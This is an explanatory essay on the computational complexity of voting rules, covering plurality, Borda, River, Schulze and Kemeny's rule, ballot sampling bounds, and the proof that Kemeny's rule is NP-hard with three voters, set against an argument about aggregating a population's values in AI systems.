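# Does the number of voters or the number of alternatives make collective choice hard to compute?

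## Voters, alternatives and what makes a voting rule hard

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Researchers have mostly asked which methods are fair. Computational social choice, a branch that formed in the early 2000s, also studies how many steps a computer needs to get from the ballots to the result, and how quickly that number rises as the election grows. Adding voters and adding alternatives can affect that number very differently, and a claim about which one matters now supports an argument about AI systems.

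### Profiles, rules and winners

In an election, n voters choose among m alternatives, which can be candidates, policies, holiday destinations or replies from a language model. Each voter ranks all m alternatives from best to worst, without ties, and the list of these rankings is called the profile. A voting rule takes a profile and returns the winning alternative, or several if they tie. Computing that outcome is called winner determination. Endriss (2023), in lecture slides on complexity, states it as the yes-or-no question of whether a given alternative is among the winners for a given profile.

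Under many rules, finding the winner only takes counting. The plurality rule elects the alternative with the most first places. The Borda rule gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it on a ballot, and elects the one with the most points. Both rules can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice* with a simplified version of an example that the Marquis de Condorcet gave in 1788. Eleven voters rank three candidates. Four voters rank them Peter, Paul, James; three rank them Paul, James, Peter; two, Paul, Peter, James; and two, James, Peter, Paul. Paul wins under plurality with 5 votes and under Borda with 14 points, but Peter is the Condorcet winner, because six of the eleven voters prefer him to Paul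 and six prefer him to James.

Sometimes no alternative beats every other by a majority. If two voters who rank James over Peter over Paul join the original eleven, a majority still prefers Peter to Paul and Paul to James, but seven of the thirteen voters now prefer James to Peter. The majority preferences then form a cycle, so each candidate loses to one of the others.

Three voters are enough to produce such a circle:

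- voter 1 ranks a over b over c
- voter 2 ranks b over c over a
- voter 3 ranks c over a over b

(Two voters cannot produce a majority cycle, because a majority of two must be unanimous and unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle.) The margin matrix is a table with m rows and m columns. Each entry is the number of voters who prefer the row's alternative to the column's, minus the number who prefer the reverse. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b and voter 2 prefers b to a, so the entry in row a, column b is 2 − 1 = +1. Swapping the row and column flips the sign, so the entry in row b, column a is −1.

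| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **b** | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **c** | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A Condorcet winner's row would have a positive number everywhere off the diagonal. No row here does, so a rule based on majorities needs some way to compromise. Kemeny's rule, roughly, picks the ranking of the alternatives that overrides as little of the voters' opinion as possible. In the cycle, the ranking a, b, c goes against only one majority (the one for c over a), while a, c, b goes against two. Dodgson's and Young's rules instead look for the smallest change to the ballots that would make some alternative a Condorcet winner.

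Each of these rules selects the best item from a large collection. Three alternatives have only 6 possible rankings, which anyone can check by hand. Ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10^18, which would take a computer 77 years to check at a billion rankings a second.

A large number of possible rankings does not by itself make a voting rule hard to compute. The difficulty depends on whether some method can find the right ranking without checking them all. Sorting twenty numbers also means picking one order out of 2.4 × 10^18, but a spreadsheet does it instantly because sorting doesn't require checking every order.

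### NP-hardness

Computer scientists call a method efficient when it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. With n voters and m alternatives, comparing every pair of alternatives on every ballot takes n × m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190,000 for a thousand voters and twenty alternatives. Doubling the voters doubles the work, and doubling the alternatives roughly quadruples it. A method that takes 2^m steps grows exponentially, since each additional alternative doubles the work. Faster hardware helps very little with such a method, because a computer twice as fast can handle only one more alternative in the same time.

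The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Brandt and colleagues give the example of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in general. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but most researchers believe this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, and decades of attempts to find such a method have failed. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If a voting problem is NP-hard, no efficient method solves it for every profile unless P = NP, but most real elections could still be easy.

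The study of winner determination began with Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*. They showed that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given alternative has won under a scheme proposed by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). Bartholdi later remarked on his web page, *Voting and social choice*, that a winner's term of office might run out before anyone could establish who had won. The 1989 paper also suggested a family of "impracticality theorems", stating that any fair voting scheme must sometimes require excessive computation. Olivier Hudry and Bernard Monjardet's group started on similar questions at about the same time.

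An NP-hardness result alone doesn't show whether the number of voters or the number of alternatives makes a problem hard. The usual proof translates a problem already known to be hard into an election, with no fixed limit on either number. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) explain in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* that many such proofs rely on McGarvey's 1953 theorem, which shows that some profile produces any given pattern of majority wins and losses among the alternatives. Later work established that producing every pattern on m alternatives takes a number of voters that grows in proportion to m/log m, almost as fast as m itself.

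A counting argument shows that a small electorate cannot produce every pattern of pairwise majority results. Twenty alternatives form 190 pairs, so there are 2^190, or about 1.6 × 10^57, patterns without ties. Three voters with 20! possible rankings each can submit at most (20!)^3, or about 1.4 × 10^55, different profiles, so they can produce fewer than one in a hundred of these patterns. A hardness proof that needs the other patterns does not cover small electorates, and showing that a rule stays hard for a handful of voters takes a separate proof.

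### Tracing the hardness to one number

Parameterized complexity is the branch of computer science that studies this sort of question. Researchers single out one number in the input, called the parameter, and ask whether that number alone causes what *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule* (Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2016) calls the "computational explosion". Four labels cover most of the answers. The running times below are made-up examples for a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

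A problem is **fixed-parameter tractable** if it can be solved in a running time that is some function of the parameter multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input. For example, suppose the parameter is the number of alternatives, m, and the running time is 2^m × n, where n is the number of voters. The running time then grows exponentially with m but only in proportion to n. With a million voters, a machine that performs a billion steps per second needs about a second for 10 alternatives, 17 minutes for 20, and 35 years for 40.

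A problem is in the class **XP** if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed value of the parameter, even if the power rises with the parameter. For example, a running time of n^m is n² when m = 2 and n^10 when m = 10, which is still polynomial but too slow to be practical. XP includes every fixed-parameter tractable problem, but the interesting members are the ones nobody can solve in time of the form 2^m × n.

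| Number of steps | 1,000 voters, 3 alternatives | 1,000,000 voters, 3 alternatives | 1,000 voters, 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^m × n | 8,000 | 8 million | about 1 million |
| n^m | 1 billion | 10^18 | 10^30 |

The middle column matters most for large populations. Going from a thousand voters to a million multiplies 2^m × n by a thousand, whatever m is. Even with only three alternatives, it multiplies n^m by a billion, which turns one second of work into about 32 years.

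If a problem is **W[1]-hard** for the parameter m, it is not fixed-parameter tractable unless a widely believed conjecture related to P ≠ NP is false. This is a reason to stop looking for a method whose running time has the form 2^m × n. Someone might still reduce n^m to n^(m/3), which would cut the case of a thousand voters and nine alternatives from 10^27 steps to a billion. But the exponent would still grow with m, and at thirty alternatives the improved method would take 10^30 steps.

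**Hard at a constant value.** The problem is NP-hard even when the parameter is a fixed small number. Now let the parameter be n, fix it at three voters, and suppose that nothing better than 2^m × n exists. Keeping n at three does no good at all. Fifty alternatives take 39 days, and a hundred take about 10^14 years. (A slow method does not show that a problem is hard, of course. The label requires a proof of NP-hardness for the fixed value.)

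The jump into this last class can be abrupt. *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (2026) covers elections in which each party must first pick one nominee. The problem is to decide whether some set of picks lets a given party win. With two voters, a computer can solve it in time proportional to the size of the input, but with three it is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), even if no party has more than two people to pick from. The result concerns choosing nominees rather than finding the winner of a finished election, but it shows that the constant can be as small as three.

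A problem can be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of alternatives, m, and still be impractical to solve, because the running time may include any computable function of m, even 2^(2^m). That factor is about 4 billion for five alternatives. For six it is about 1.8 × 10^19, which at a billion steps per second means nearly six centuries of machine time before accounting for the number of voters. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014) warn in *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* that many of the positive results for few alternatives depend on a general theorem about integer programming that is mainly of theoretical interest, and that those results may do little more than classify the problem.

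### Two tests and two readings

Two tests separate the influence of voters from that of alternatives.

- **The voter test:** hold m fixed and let n grow. This is the situation of a national election, with a few names on the ballot and millions of voters.
- **The alternative test:** hold n fixed and let m grow. This is the situation of a hiring committee with a few members and hundreds of applications, or of a search service that merges the rankings of a few search engines over a huge number of web pages.

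The hiring committee example comes from *Elections with Few Voters* (2014). In it, Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues complain that researchers had put very little effort into small electorates, possibly because people think of presidential elections first. Bredereck and colleagues report that treating the number of alternatives, m, as the parameter often gives positive results, and that treating the number of voters, n, as the parameter gives fewer. This asymmetry is probably the source of the common claim that voting is hard "only in the number of alternatives".

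But that phrase can mean two things. It can mean that the rule is easy when there are few alternatives, which the voter test checks, or that the rule stays hard when there are few voters, which the alternative test checks. These claims are not equivalent, though people treat them as interchangeable.

The claim that the number of alternatives makes a voting rule hard can mean that the rule is easy when alternatives are few, or that it stays hard when voters are few. Two imaginary rules show the difference. With m alternatives and n voters, evaluating the first takes 2^m × n steps, and no method does fundamentally better, so the claim is true in both senses. Evaluating the second takes 2^k × n × m steps, where k is the smaller of n and m. At a billion steps per second, ten alternatives and a million voters take about 10 seconds, and so do ten voters and a million alternatives. The second rule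 is easy when either number is small, so the claim is true only in the first sense. The rule is hard only when both numbers are large, and then it makes little sense to attribute the difficulty to the alternatives alone.

Kemeny's rule is easy to compute when there are few alternatives but can be hard even when there are few voters, according to Bredereck and colleagues. One version of Young's rule is easy in both cases. With few voters, a computer can try every subset of them, as Caragiannis and colleagues point out.

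### The argument about AI systems

The claim about voting becomes a claim about AI in the following argument:

1. The hardness of collective choice comes from the number of alternatives and hardly at all from the number of voters.
2. The possible behaviours of an AI system form an unbounded set of alternatives.
3. Therefore combining the values of a whole population is computationally easy for an AI system, and the space of possible behaviours is the real bottleneck.

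The second premise is easy to illustrate. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 strings of a hundred words. Most of them are gibberish, but an AI system can also produce longer strings.

The first premise combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that a population is easy to aggregate, which means that computation stays easy as the number of voters (n) grows and the number of alternatives (m) stays fixed. The other is that the space of behaviours is the bottleneck, which means that computation becomes hard as m grows, even with very few voters.

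Results on winner determination assume that the profile already exists, with every voter's ranking of every alternative written down, but nobody can rank 10^470 replies. An AI system meant to reflect a population's values would have to work from a short list, a compact description of the alternatives, or a score learned from a limited number of human judgments. People then have to answer questions, and some process has to produce outputs worth judging. The numbers of human answers, model outputs and computing steps required can each grow with n and m at a different rate.

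## Counting and sampling ballots

The number of voters affects the computation when ballots are tallied. A computer reads each ballot once and adds its contents to a running total. Under plurality it adds one point per ballot, and under Borda it adds m scores, one for each alternative. Filling the margin matrix from n ballots takes more work, n × m(m − 1)/2 comparisons in all.

Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on each ballot in an election with 100 million voters takes 4.5 billion comparisons. A machine that performs a billion comparisons a second finishes in 4.5 seconds. Election officials could also split the job among polling stations, since the national matrix of pairwise counts is the sum of the stations' matrices. A station with 10,000 ballots makes 450,000 comparisons.

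With a million voters and a million alternatives, the number of voters is a hundredth of what it was before, but there are about 5 × 10^11 pairs of alternatives, and the total rises to about 5 × 10^17 comparisons. The same machine would need 16 years. Storing the finished matrix would take 2 terabytes, at four bytes per pair.

A better algorithm might reduce this, but probably only to a limited extent. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (2021) proves that filling the matrix is equivalent to a well-studied problem called the dominance product, which computer scientists believe takes at least about m^2.5 steps when there are about as many voters as alternatives. For a million of each, that is 10^15 steps, which would take 12 days instead of 16 years.

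### Rules that finish soon after the tally

Plurality and Borda need only the totals. Copeland's rule elects the alternative that wins the most pairwise contests, so the computer counts the positive numbers in each row of the margin matrix. The Schulze method also starts from the matrix, but lets one alternative beat another through a chain of majorities. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and an alternative wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* gives an algorithm that finds the winners in little more time than it takes to read the matrix.

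The River method is a recent rule of the same family, and simple enough to run by hand. Jobst Heitzig described it in a mailing-list post in 2004, and Döring, Brill and Heitzig introduced it formally in *The River Method* (2025). It has four steps:

1. List the pairwise majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and draw an arrow from the winner of each contest to the loser.
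3. Skip an arrow if the loser already has one pointing to it, or if the new arrow would complete a cycle.
4. Elect the alternative that has no arrow pointing to it.

The thirteen voters who produced a cycle among Peter, Paul and James prefer Paul to James by 9 to 4 (a margin of 5), Peter to Paul by 8 to 5 (a margin of 3), and James to Peter by 7 to 6 (a margin of 1). River draws the first two arrows and skips the third because it would complete the cycle, so Peter wins. Plurality would elect Paul, and Copeland's rule would leave all three tied with one win each. If someone objects that a majority prefers James to Peter, one can reply by following the arrows, since Peter beats Paul and Paul beats James, both by larger margins.

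With ten alternatives, there are at most 45 arrows to consider. No alternative has more than one arrow pointing to it, so each cycle check follows arrows backwards for at most nine steps. Everything after the tally therefore takes several hundred steps, whether ten people voted or a hundred million. For m alternatives, even the crude cycle check takes at most about m³/2 steps in total.

When two majorities have equal margins, someone has to decide which comes first, and that decision can favour one alternative. A neutral approach is to elect every alternative that wins under at least one ordering of the tied majorities, but forty tied majorities have 40! orderings, far too many to try. Ranked Pairs is an older method that works like River but allows several arrows to point at the same alternative. Brill and Fischer proved in 2012 that deciding whether a given alternative wins Ranked Pairs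 under this neutral approach is NP-complete.

River is easier. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method that follows all the orderings at once. The steps it describes add up to at most about m^6 for m alternatives, which is a million for ten alternatives and 10^18 for a thousand. The number of voters doesn't appear in that bound. If anything, a large electorate helps, because equal margins are more common in small electorates. With three voters, for example, every margin is 1 or 3.

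### Why a sample can replace the full count

The winner under these rules depends only on proportions, so duplicating every ballot would not change it. A computer can therefore find the winner without all the ballots, provided it can estimate, for each pair of alternatives, the share of voters who prefer the first to the second.

The share in a random sample of s ballots typically differs from the true share by about 1/(2√s) or less. For 10,000 ballots that is half a percentage point, whether they come from a city or the whole world, because the formula doesn't include the size of the population.

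Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee. For any one pair, the chance that the sample share misses the true share by t or more is at most

2e^(−2st²).

The estimates have to be right for all m(m − 1)/2 pairs at once. The union bound handles this: the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. (This holds even though the errors are related, since they all come from the same ballots.) Multiplying the chance for one pair by the number of pairs gives at most

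m(m − 1)e^(−2st²).

For 95% confidence this must be no more than 0.05. Setting t to 0.01, one percentage point, and solving for s gives

s ≥ ln(m(m − 1)/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 5,000 × ln(20m(m − 1)).

For ten alternatives the logarithm is about 7.5, so about 37,500 ballots are enough. For a million alternatives it is about 30.6, and the sample grows to about 153,000.

| Alternatives | Sampled ballots | Comparisons to fill the matrix from the sample |
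|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| 10 | 37,500 | 1.7 million |
| 1,000 | 84,000 | 4.2 × 10^10 |
| 1,000,000 | 153,000 | 7.7 × 10^16 |

(An electorate smaller than the required sample should simply count everything.)

Sampling ballots makes the work almost independent of the number of voters, but the work still grows steeply with the number of alternatives. Going from ten alternatives to a million requires only four times as many sampled ballots but about 45 billion times as many comparisons. With 100 million voters and ten alternatives, sampling cuts the work from 4.5 billion comparisons to 1.7 million. With a million voters and a million alternatives, it cuts the computing time from 16 years to about two and a half.

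Increasing confidence takes relatively few extra ballots. For ten alternatives, reducing the chance of an error from one in twenty to one in a million raises the number needed from 37,500 to about 92,000. Increasing precision takes many more, because the number of ballots is proportional to 1/t². With a one-in-twenty chance of error, estimating the shares to within a tenth of a percentage point instead of one percentage point takes a hundred times as many ballots, or about 3.7 million.

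### How many ballots it takes to find the winner

Predicting an election's winner often doesn't require knowing every pairwise share to within a point. In *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015) asked how many ballots must be sampled to predict the winner. They assume that the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots whose alteration could change the winner, is at least εn, and they allow the prediction to be wrong with probability δ. Their bounds on the sample size are given below, without constant factors and with δ treated as fixed in the lower bounds that contain m.

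| Rule | Enough ballots | Any method needs at least |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log(1/δ)/ε² | log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Borda | log(m/δ)/ε² | log(m)/ε² |
| Maximin | log(m/δ)/ε² | log(m)/ε² |
| Copeland | log³(m/δ)/ε² | log(m)/ε² |
| Single transferable vote | m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² | log(1/δ)/ε² |

Maximin elects the alternative whose worst pairwise result is least bad. Single transferable vote, or ranked-choice voting, repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices.

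None of these bounds contains n. The 1/ε² in all of them comes from the simplest case, two alternatives and a narrow majority. Distinguishing an electorate in which a share ½ + ε favours the first alternative from one in which the same share favours the second requires a sampling error smaller than ε, and halving ε takes four times as many ballots.

The sample size needed for plurality doesn't depend on m either. Although a million alternatives give a million chances for a sampling error, their first-place shares must add up to one, so nearly all of them have tiny shares. An alternative with a tiny share is very unlikely to look like the winner in a large random sample.

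Under Borda, an alternative can do well on many ballots without being first on any of them, and the number of ballots that must be sampled grows with log m. To prove this, Bhattacharyya and Dey construct m electorates, each with a different winner. In each electorate, all rankings are about equally common, but those that place the winner in the top half are slightly more common. A single ballot gives only about ε² of information about which electorate it came from, so identifying the electorate takes about log(m)/ε² ballots.

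For single transferable vote the two bounds are far apart. The required sample might grow with the cube of m or not at all.

The paper also gives a general bound for any rule that depends only on proportions, based on estimating how common each of the m! rankings is, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. Dey's thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), gives the constants. With ten alternatives, a margin of victory of 10% and 95% confidence, the bound is about 10^17 ballots, millions of times the number of people alive. The bounds in the table are much smaller because they require estimating only a few scores or pairwise shares.

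Elections with districts need more care, because the sample has to be enough to predict who wins the most districts, and a district can be close even when the country isn't. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (De, Kar and Sanyal, 2026) shows that about 1/ε² ballots are still enough, up to logarithmic factors in ε, δ and m. The best earlier method, which handled only two alternatives, needed about 1/ε⁴ ballots for districts of similar size and 1/ε⁶ for arbitrary ones. At a margin of 10%, ignoring the other factors, the three figures are 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 ballots.

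A pollster doesn't know ε in advance. De and colleagues explain that in a single plurality election, the pollster can start with rough estimates and keep halving the permitted error until the gap between the two leaders is clearly larger than that error. This requires sampling only slightly more ballots than if the pollster had known ε from the start.

All of these results concern the number of ballots, and the computation can still be hard when the sample is small. For example, the results cover Kemeny's rule, which is NP-hard to evaluate. After sampling enough ballots, a computer still has to search for the best ranking.

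### Where sampling fails

If a single ballot can change the winner, only a full count is safe, because a sample may miss that ballot. Micha and Shah (2020), in *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, try to predict the whole final ranking without assuming a comfortable margin, under rules that give points for each position on a ballot. For every such rule except plurality and veto (which elects the alternative with the fewest last places), there are elections in which a sample of all the ballots but one always fails to predict the ranking.

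A version of their example has 101 voters and seven alternatives. Fifty voters rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, g, and fifty rank them in the opposite order. The last voter ranks them a, f, c, d, e, b, g. Under Borda, the first 100 ballots leave all the alternatives tied, and the last ballot puts a ahead of g and f ahead of b. But if any one ballot is missing, at least one of those two pairs is tied, so no sample of 100 reproduces the result. Borda's worst-case accuracy is still zero when the sample only has to predict the winner.

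Sampling can also fail under ranked-choice voting. Iceland, Kahng and Saber (2024), in *Sampling Winners in Ranked Choice Voting*, construct elections with four alternatives in which every sample that leaves out just one ballot elects the wrong alternative. A single randomly drawn ballot does better, because its first choice is the true winner with probability at least one in eight.

Real elections are rarely as finely balanced as these. Iceland and colleagues also tested 275 real elections, with between 143 and 39,401 votes each, and found that larger samples did predict the winner better on average. How well sampling works also depends a great deal on how much voters agree. Micha and Shah simulated elections with 1,000 voters and five alternatives. When the voters' rankings clustered around a common one, 3% of the ballots predicted the full result at least 98% of the time for every rule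 they tried. When all rankings were equally likely, a sample of that size was right no more than 4% of the time.

A near-tie also matters less if the aim is just to find something that many people favour, rather than to determine the legal winner of an election. Under plurality or Borda, if a sample leads to the wrong choice between two nearly tied alternatives, the chosen one still has almost the same score as the other.

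Unrepresentative samples are a more serious problem because collecting more ballots doesn't fix them. Micha and Shah point out that if 49 out of 100 voters report that they prefer a to b, the other 51 could all prefer b. Samples can also mislead when one side is more likely to respond. Suppose 52% of a population prefers b, but half of b's supporters respond to a survey and 60% of a's supporters do. Then nearly 53% of the responses favour a, and even a survey of ten million people will almost certainly give the wrong result. Hoeffding's inequality assumes random draws, so its guarantee doesn't apply here.

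Even a perfectly random sample can miss a small minority entirely. In a population of 100 million, a sample of 37,500 people has about a 69% chance of including no one from a group of 1,000. This hardly matters for a majority vote, since so few people would rarely change the outcome, but it matters a lot if the decision is supposed to protect them. Learning a minority's preferences to the same precision takes about 37,500 ballots from that minority. If the minority makes up 1% of the population and the pollster can't seek out its members, the pollster would have to sample about 3.75 million people.

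Sampling reduces the number of ballots but not their length. Bhattacharyya and Dey assume that each query reveals a voter's full ranking, and the Hoeffding calculation above rests on the same assumption. Voters can reasonably be asked to rank ten alternatives. With a million alternatives, each of the 153,000 people in the sample would have to rank all million, filling 153 billion places on ballots in total, but people will answer only a limited number of questions. Under plurality, a voter names only a first choice but still has to look through the alternatives to find it.

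## Finding a consensus ranking: Kemeny's rule

Once the tally is finished, River and Copeland's rule need very little further computation, but Kemeny's rule still requires a search for the ranking closest to all the ballots taken together. The alternative at the top of that ranking wins. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the rule in 1959.

Closeness here means a small Kendall-tau distance, which is the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings order differently. The rankings a, b, c and b, c, a are at distance 2 because they disagree about a and b and about a and c. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the ballots.

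For example, the thirteen voters with the majority cycle prefer Peter to Paul by 8 to 5, Paul to James by 9 to 4, and James to Peter by 7 to 6.

| Ranking | Majorities it overrides | Sum of overridden margins | Total distance to the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, Paul, James | James over Peter | 1 | 16 |
| Paul, James, Peter | Peter over Paul | 3 | 18 |
| Paul, Peter, James | Peter over Paul, James over Peter | 4 | 19 |
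| James, Peter, Paul | Paul over James | 5 | 20 |
| Peter, James, Paul | Paul over James, James over Peter | 6 | 21 |
| James, Paul, Peter | Paul over James, Peter over Paul | 8 | 23 |

Peter wins, as he does under River. The last column is always 15 more than the one before it, and this is no accident. A ranking that puts Peter above Paul disagrees with the 5 voters in the minority. A ranking that puts Paul above Peter disagrees with 8 voters, which is the same 5 plus the margin of 3. Every ranking therefore pays for the three minorities (5 + 4 + 6 = 15) and pays extra for each majority it overrides. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, gives the general formula, where n_ab is the number of voters who prefer a to b:

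total distance = (sum over all pairs of the smaller of n_ab and n_ba) + (sum of the overridden margins).

The first sum is the same for every ranking, so the choice between rankings depends only on the second. After tallying the ballots, a computer can work from the margin matrix alone.

### Few alternatives

Trying all m! rankings is impractical beyond about fifteen alternatives, but dynamic programming over subsets is much faster. It first finds the best ranking of every small set of alternatives, then uses those results to rank larger sets.

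1. Record a cost of 0 for every set that contains a single alternative.
2. Go through the sets of two alternatives, then the sets of three, and so on. For each member x of a set, suppose that x comes last. The cost is the recorded cost of the set without x, plus the margin of every majority that prefers x to another member.
3. Record the lowest of these costs, and which x produced it.
4. On reaching the full set, read off which alternative comes last. Remove it, look up which one comes last in the remaining set, and continue up to the top.

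In the example, each pair has cost 0, since the majority's favourite can go first. For the full set, putting James last costs 1, because a majority prefers him to Peter. Putting Peter last costs 3, and putting Paul last costs 5. James therefore goes last, and the recorded order for the other two is Peter above Paul.

The method works because the penalty for putting x last depends on which alternatives are above x, but not on their order. Ten alternatives above x can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the computer needs to keep only the best one. There are about 2^m sets of alternatives, each with at most m choices for last place, and each choice requires adding at most m margins, so the method takes about 2^m × m² steps after the tally.

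| Alternatives | Possible rankings | Steps, about 2^m × m² | Time at a billion steps a second | Memory at 4 bytes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 100,000 | 0.0001 seconds | 4 kilobytes |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^8 | 0.4 seconds | 4 megabytes |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 10^12 | 16 minutes | 4 gigabytes |
| 40 | 8 × 10^47 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 20 days | 4 terabytes |
| 50 | 3 × 10^64 | 3 × 10^18 | 89 years | 4,500 terabytes |

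None of these figures depends on the number of voters. If 100 million people ranked twenty alternatives, the search would take under half a second once officials had added up the pairwise counts. Kemeny's rule is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in m and easily passes the voter test.

Many other rules pass it for the same reason. Xia (2014), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Integer Generalized Scoring Rules*, considers rules that turn each ballot into a list of whole numbers, add up the lists, and choose a winner from the order of the totals. For Kemeny's rule, the list could contain the ballot's distance to each of the m! possible rankings. The list can grow enormously with m, but extra voters only add more lists to sum, so the work grows in proportion to n. The theorem covers ranked-choice voting, the Schulze method and Slater's rule, which works like Kemeny's but counts overridden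 majorities without weighting them by margin. Xia concedes that the results for specific rules "may not be particularly exciting", and the subset method is faster for Kemeny's rule. The general theorem is more useful for explaining why so many rules can handle large electorates.

### Few voters and the feedback arc set problem

Kemeny's rule is easy to compute with two voters. A best ranking follows the voters on every pair they agree about. If they disagree about a pair, any ranking contradicts exactly one of them, so either order adds the same amount to the total disagreement. Each voter's ballot is therefore a best ranking, and an alternative can come first in some best ranking unless both voters place the same rival above it.

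Larger electorates are easier to analyse as a network. Each alternative is a point, and an arrow labelled with the margin runs from the winner of each pairwise contest to the loser. Reversing the arrows that a ranking contradicts leaves a network without cycles. Finding the best ranking is the same as finding the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal removes every cycle. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem, and it is NP-hard.

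This link alone doesn't prove that Kemeny's rule is hard, because elections might produce only the easy networks. McGarvey's theorem closes the gap by building an election for any network. For each arrow from a to b, add two voters:

- one who ranks a first, b second, and all the others below them in some order
- one who ranks all the others in the opposite order, then a, then b

The two voters both rank a above b but disagree about every other pair, so their combined margin is 2 for a over b and 0 elsewhere. Adding two such voters for each arrow produces the whole network. With twenty alternatives and an arrow between every pair, this takes 380 voters.

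No fixed number of voters can produce every network, so a proof that Kemeny's rule is hard to compute for a few voters has to start from hard networks that a few voters can produce.

Even numbers of voters are the simpler case. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues proved in 2001 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with four voters, and Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng later corrected a small error in the proof. Bachmeier and colleagues give a short version, which puts a new alternative e in the middle of each arrow, so that an arrow from a to b becomes one from a to e and one from e to b. The number of arrows that have to be reversed stays the same, because any cycle that used the old arrow now uses both halves, and reversing one half is enough to break it. The arrows into new alternatives form one group, and the arrows out of them form another. Each group consists of separate stars, in which one original alternative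 has arrows to or from several new ones. Two voters can produce any collection of separate stars, so four voters can produce the whole network.

The result extends to six voters, eight voters and so on, because adding two voters with exactly opposite ballots changes no margin.

With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so every pair of alternatives has an arrow between them. Such a network is called a tournament. The four-voter proof relies on many pairs being tied, so it doesn't carry over. Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked in 1992 whether the feedback arc set problem remains NP-hard for tournaments, and Noga Alon proved in 2006 that it does. Vincent Conitzer then found an explicit construction, and Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven voters can produce a slightly modified version of it. One voter's ranking gets most of the arrows right, and three pairs of voters correct the rest.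 The two voters in each pair cancel each other out except on one batch of arrows.

This left the cases of three and five voters open. Three voters cannot produce every tournament, even on eight alternatives, and Peters found simple cases in which they cannot produce Conitzer's tournaments, so he needed a new construction.

### Hard with three voters

Peters starts from MAX CUT, the problem of splitting a network of linked points into a left group and a right group so that as many links as possible connect the two groups. With three points all linked to each other, for example, at most two of the three links can connect the two groups. MAX CUT is NP-hard, so if every instance can be translated into a three-voter election, then Kemeny's rule is NP-hard with three voters.

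The translation uses a small election with two best rankings. Three voters rank six alternatives:

- voter 1: A, E, F, B, C, D
- voter 2: B, D, F, A, C, E
- voter 3: C, D, E, A, B, F

The voters split two to one on every pair, so every margin is 1. The majorities follow alphabetical order, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. This creates three cycles with no majority in common: A beats B, B beats D and D beats A; B beats C, C beats E and E beats B; and C beats D, D beats F and F beats C. A ranking has to override at least one majority in each cycle, so it overrides at least three. Of the 720 rankings, only ABCDEF and DAEBFC override exactly three.

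Peters gives each point of the MAX CUT network its own group of six alternatives and treats the first ranking of the group as "left" and the second as "right". A best ranking of all the alternatives then assigns every point a side. To protect this arrangement, he replaces each of the six alternatives with a block of M near-identical ones, where M is very large. Putting two blocks in the wrong order overrides M² majorities, which is more than any rearrangement elsewhere could make up for.

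He then adds two alternatives for each link. Placing the first adds M extra disagreements with the voters unless at least one end of the link is on the left, and placing the second adds M extra unless at least one end is on the right. A link meets both conditions only if its ends are on different sides, so every link that crosses between the groups reduces the total number of disagreements by M. The total for the best ranking therefore determines the largest number of links that can cross.

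Three voters can produce all these majorities because each of them decides some. Voters 2 and 3 disagree about how a link's two alternatives compare with the blocks at one end of the link, so voter 1 decides those comparisons. At the other end, voters 1 and 2 disagree, so voter 3 decides. Voter 2 decides the comparisons with one more group, which is halfway between the two ends in the numbering of the points.

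Adding two opposite ballots doesn't change the outcome, so the result also covers five voters, and Kemeny's rule is now known to be NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three upwards. It fails the alternative test with three voters, the smallest number at which it could have failed. For this rule, the claim that hardness comes from the number of alternatives is true in both senses.

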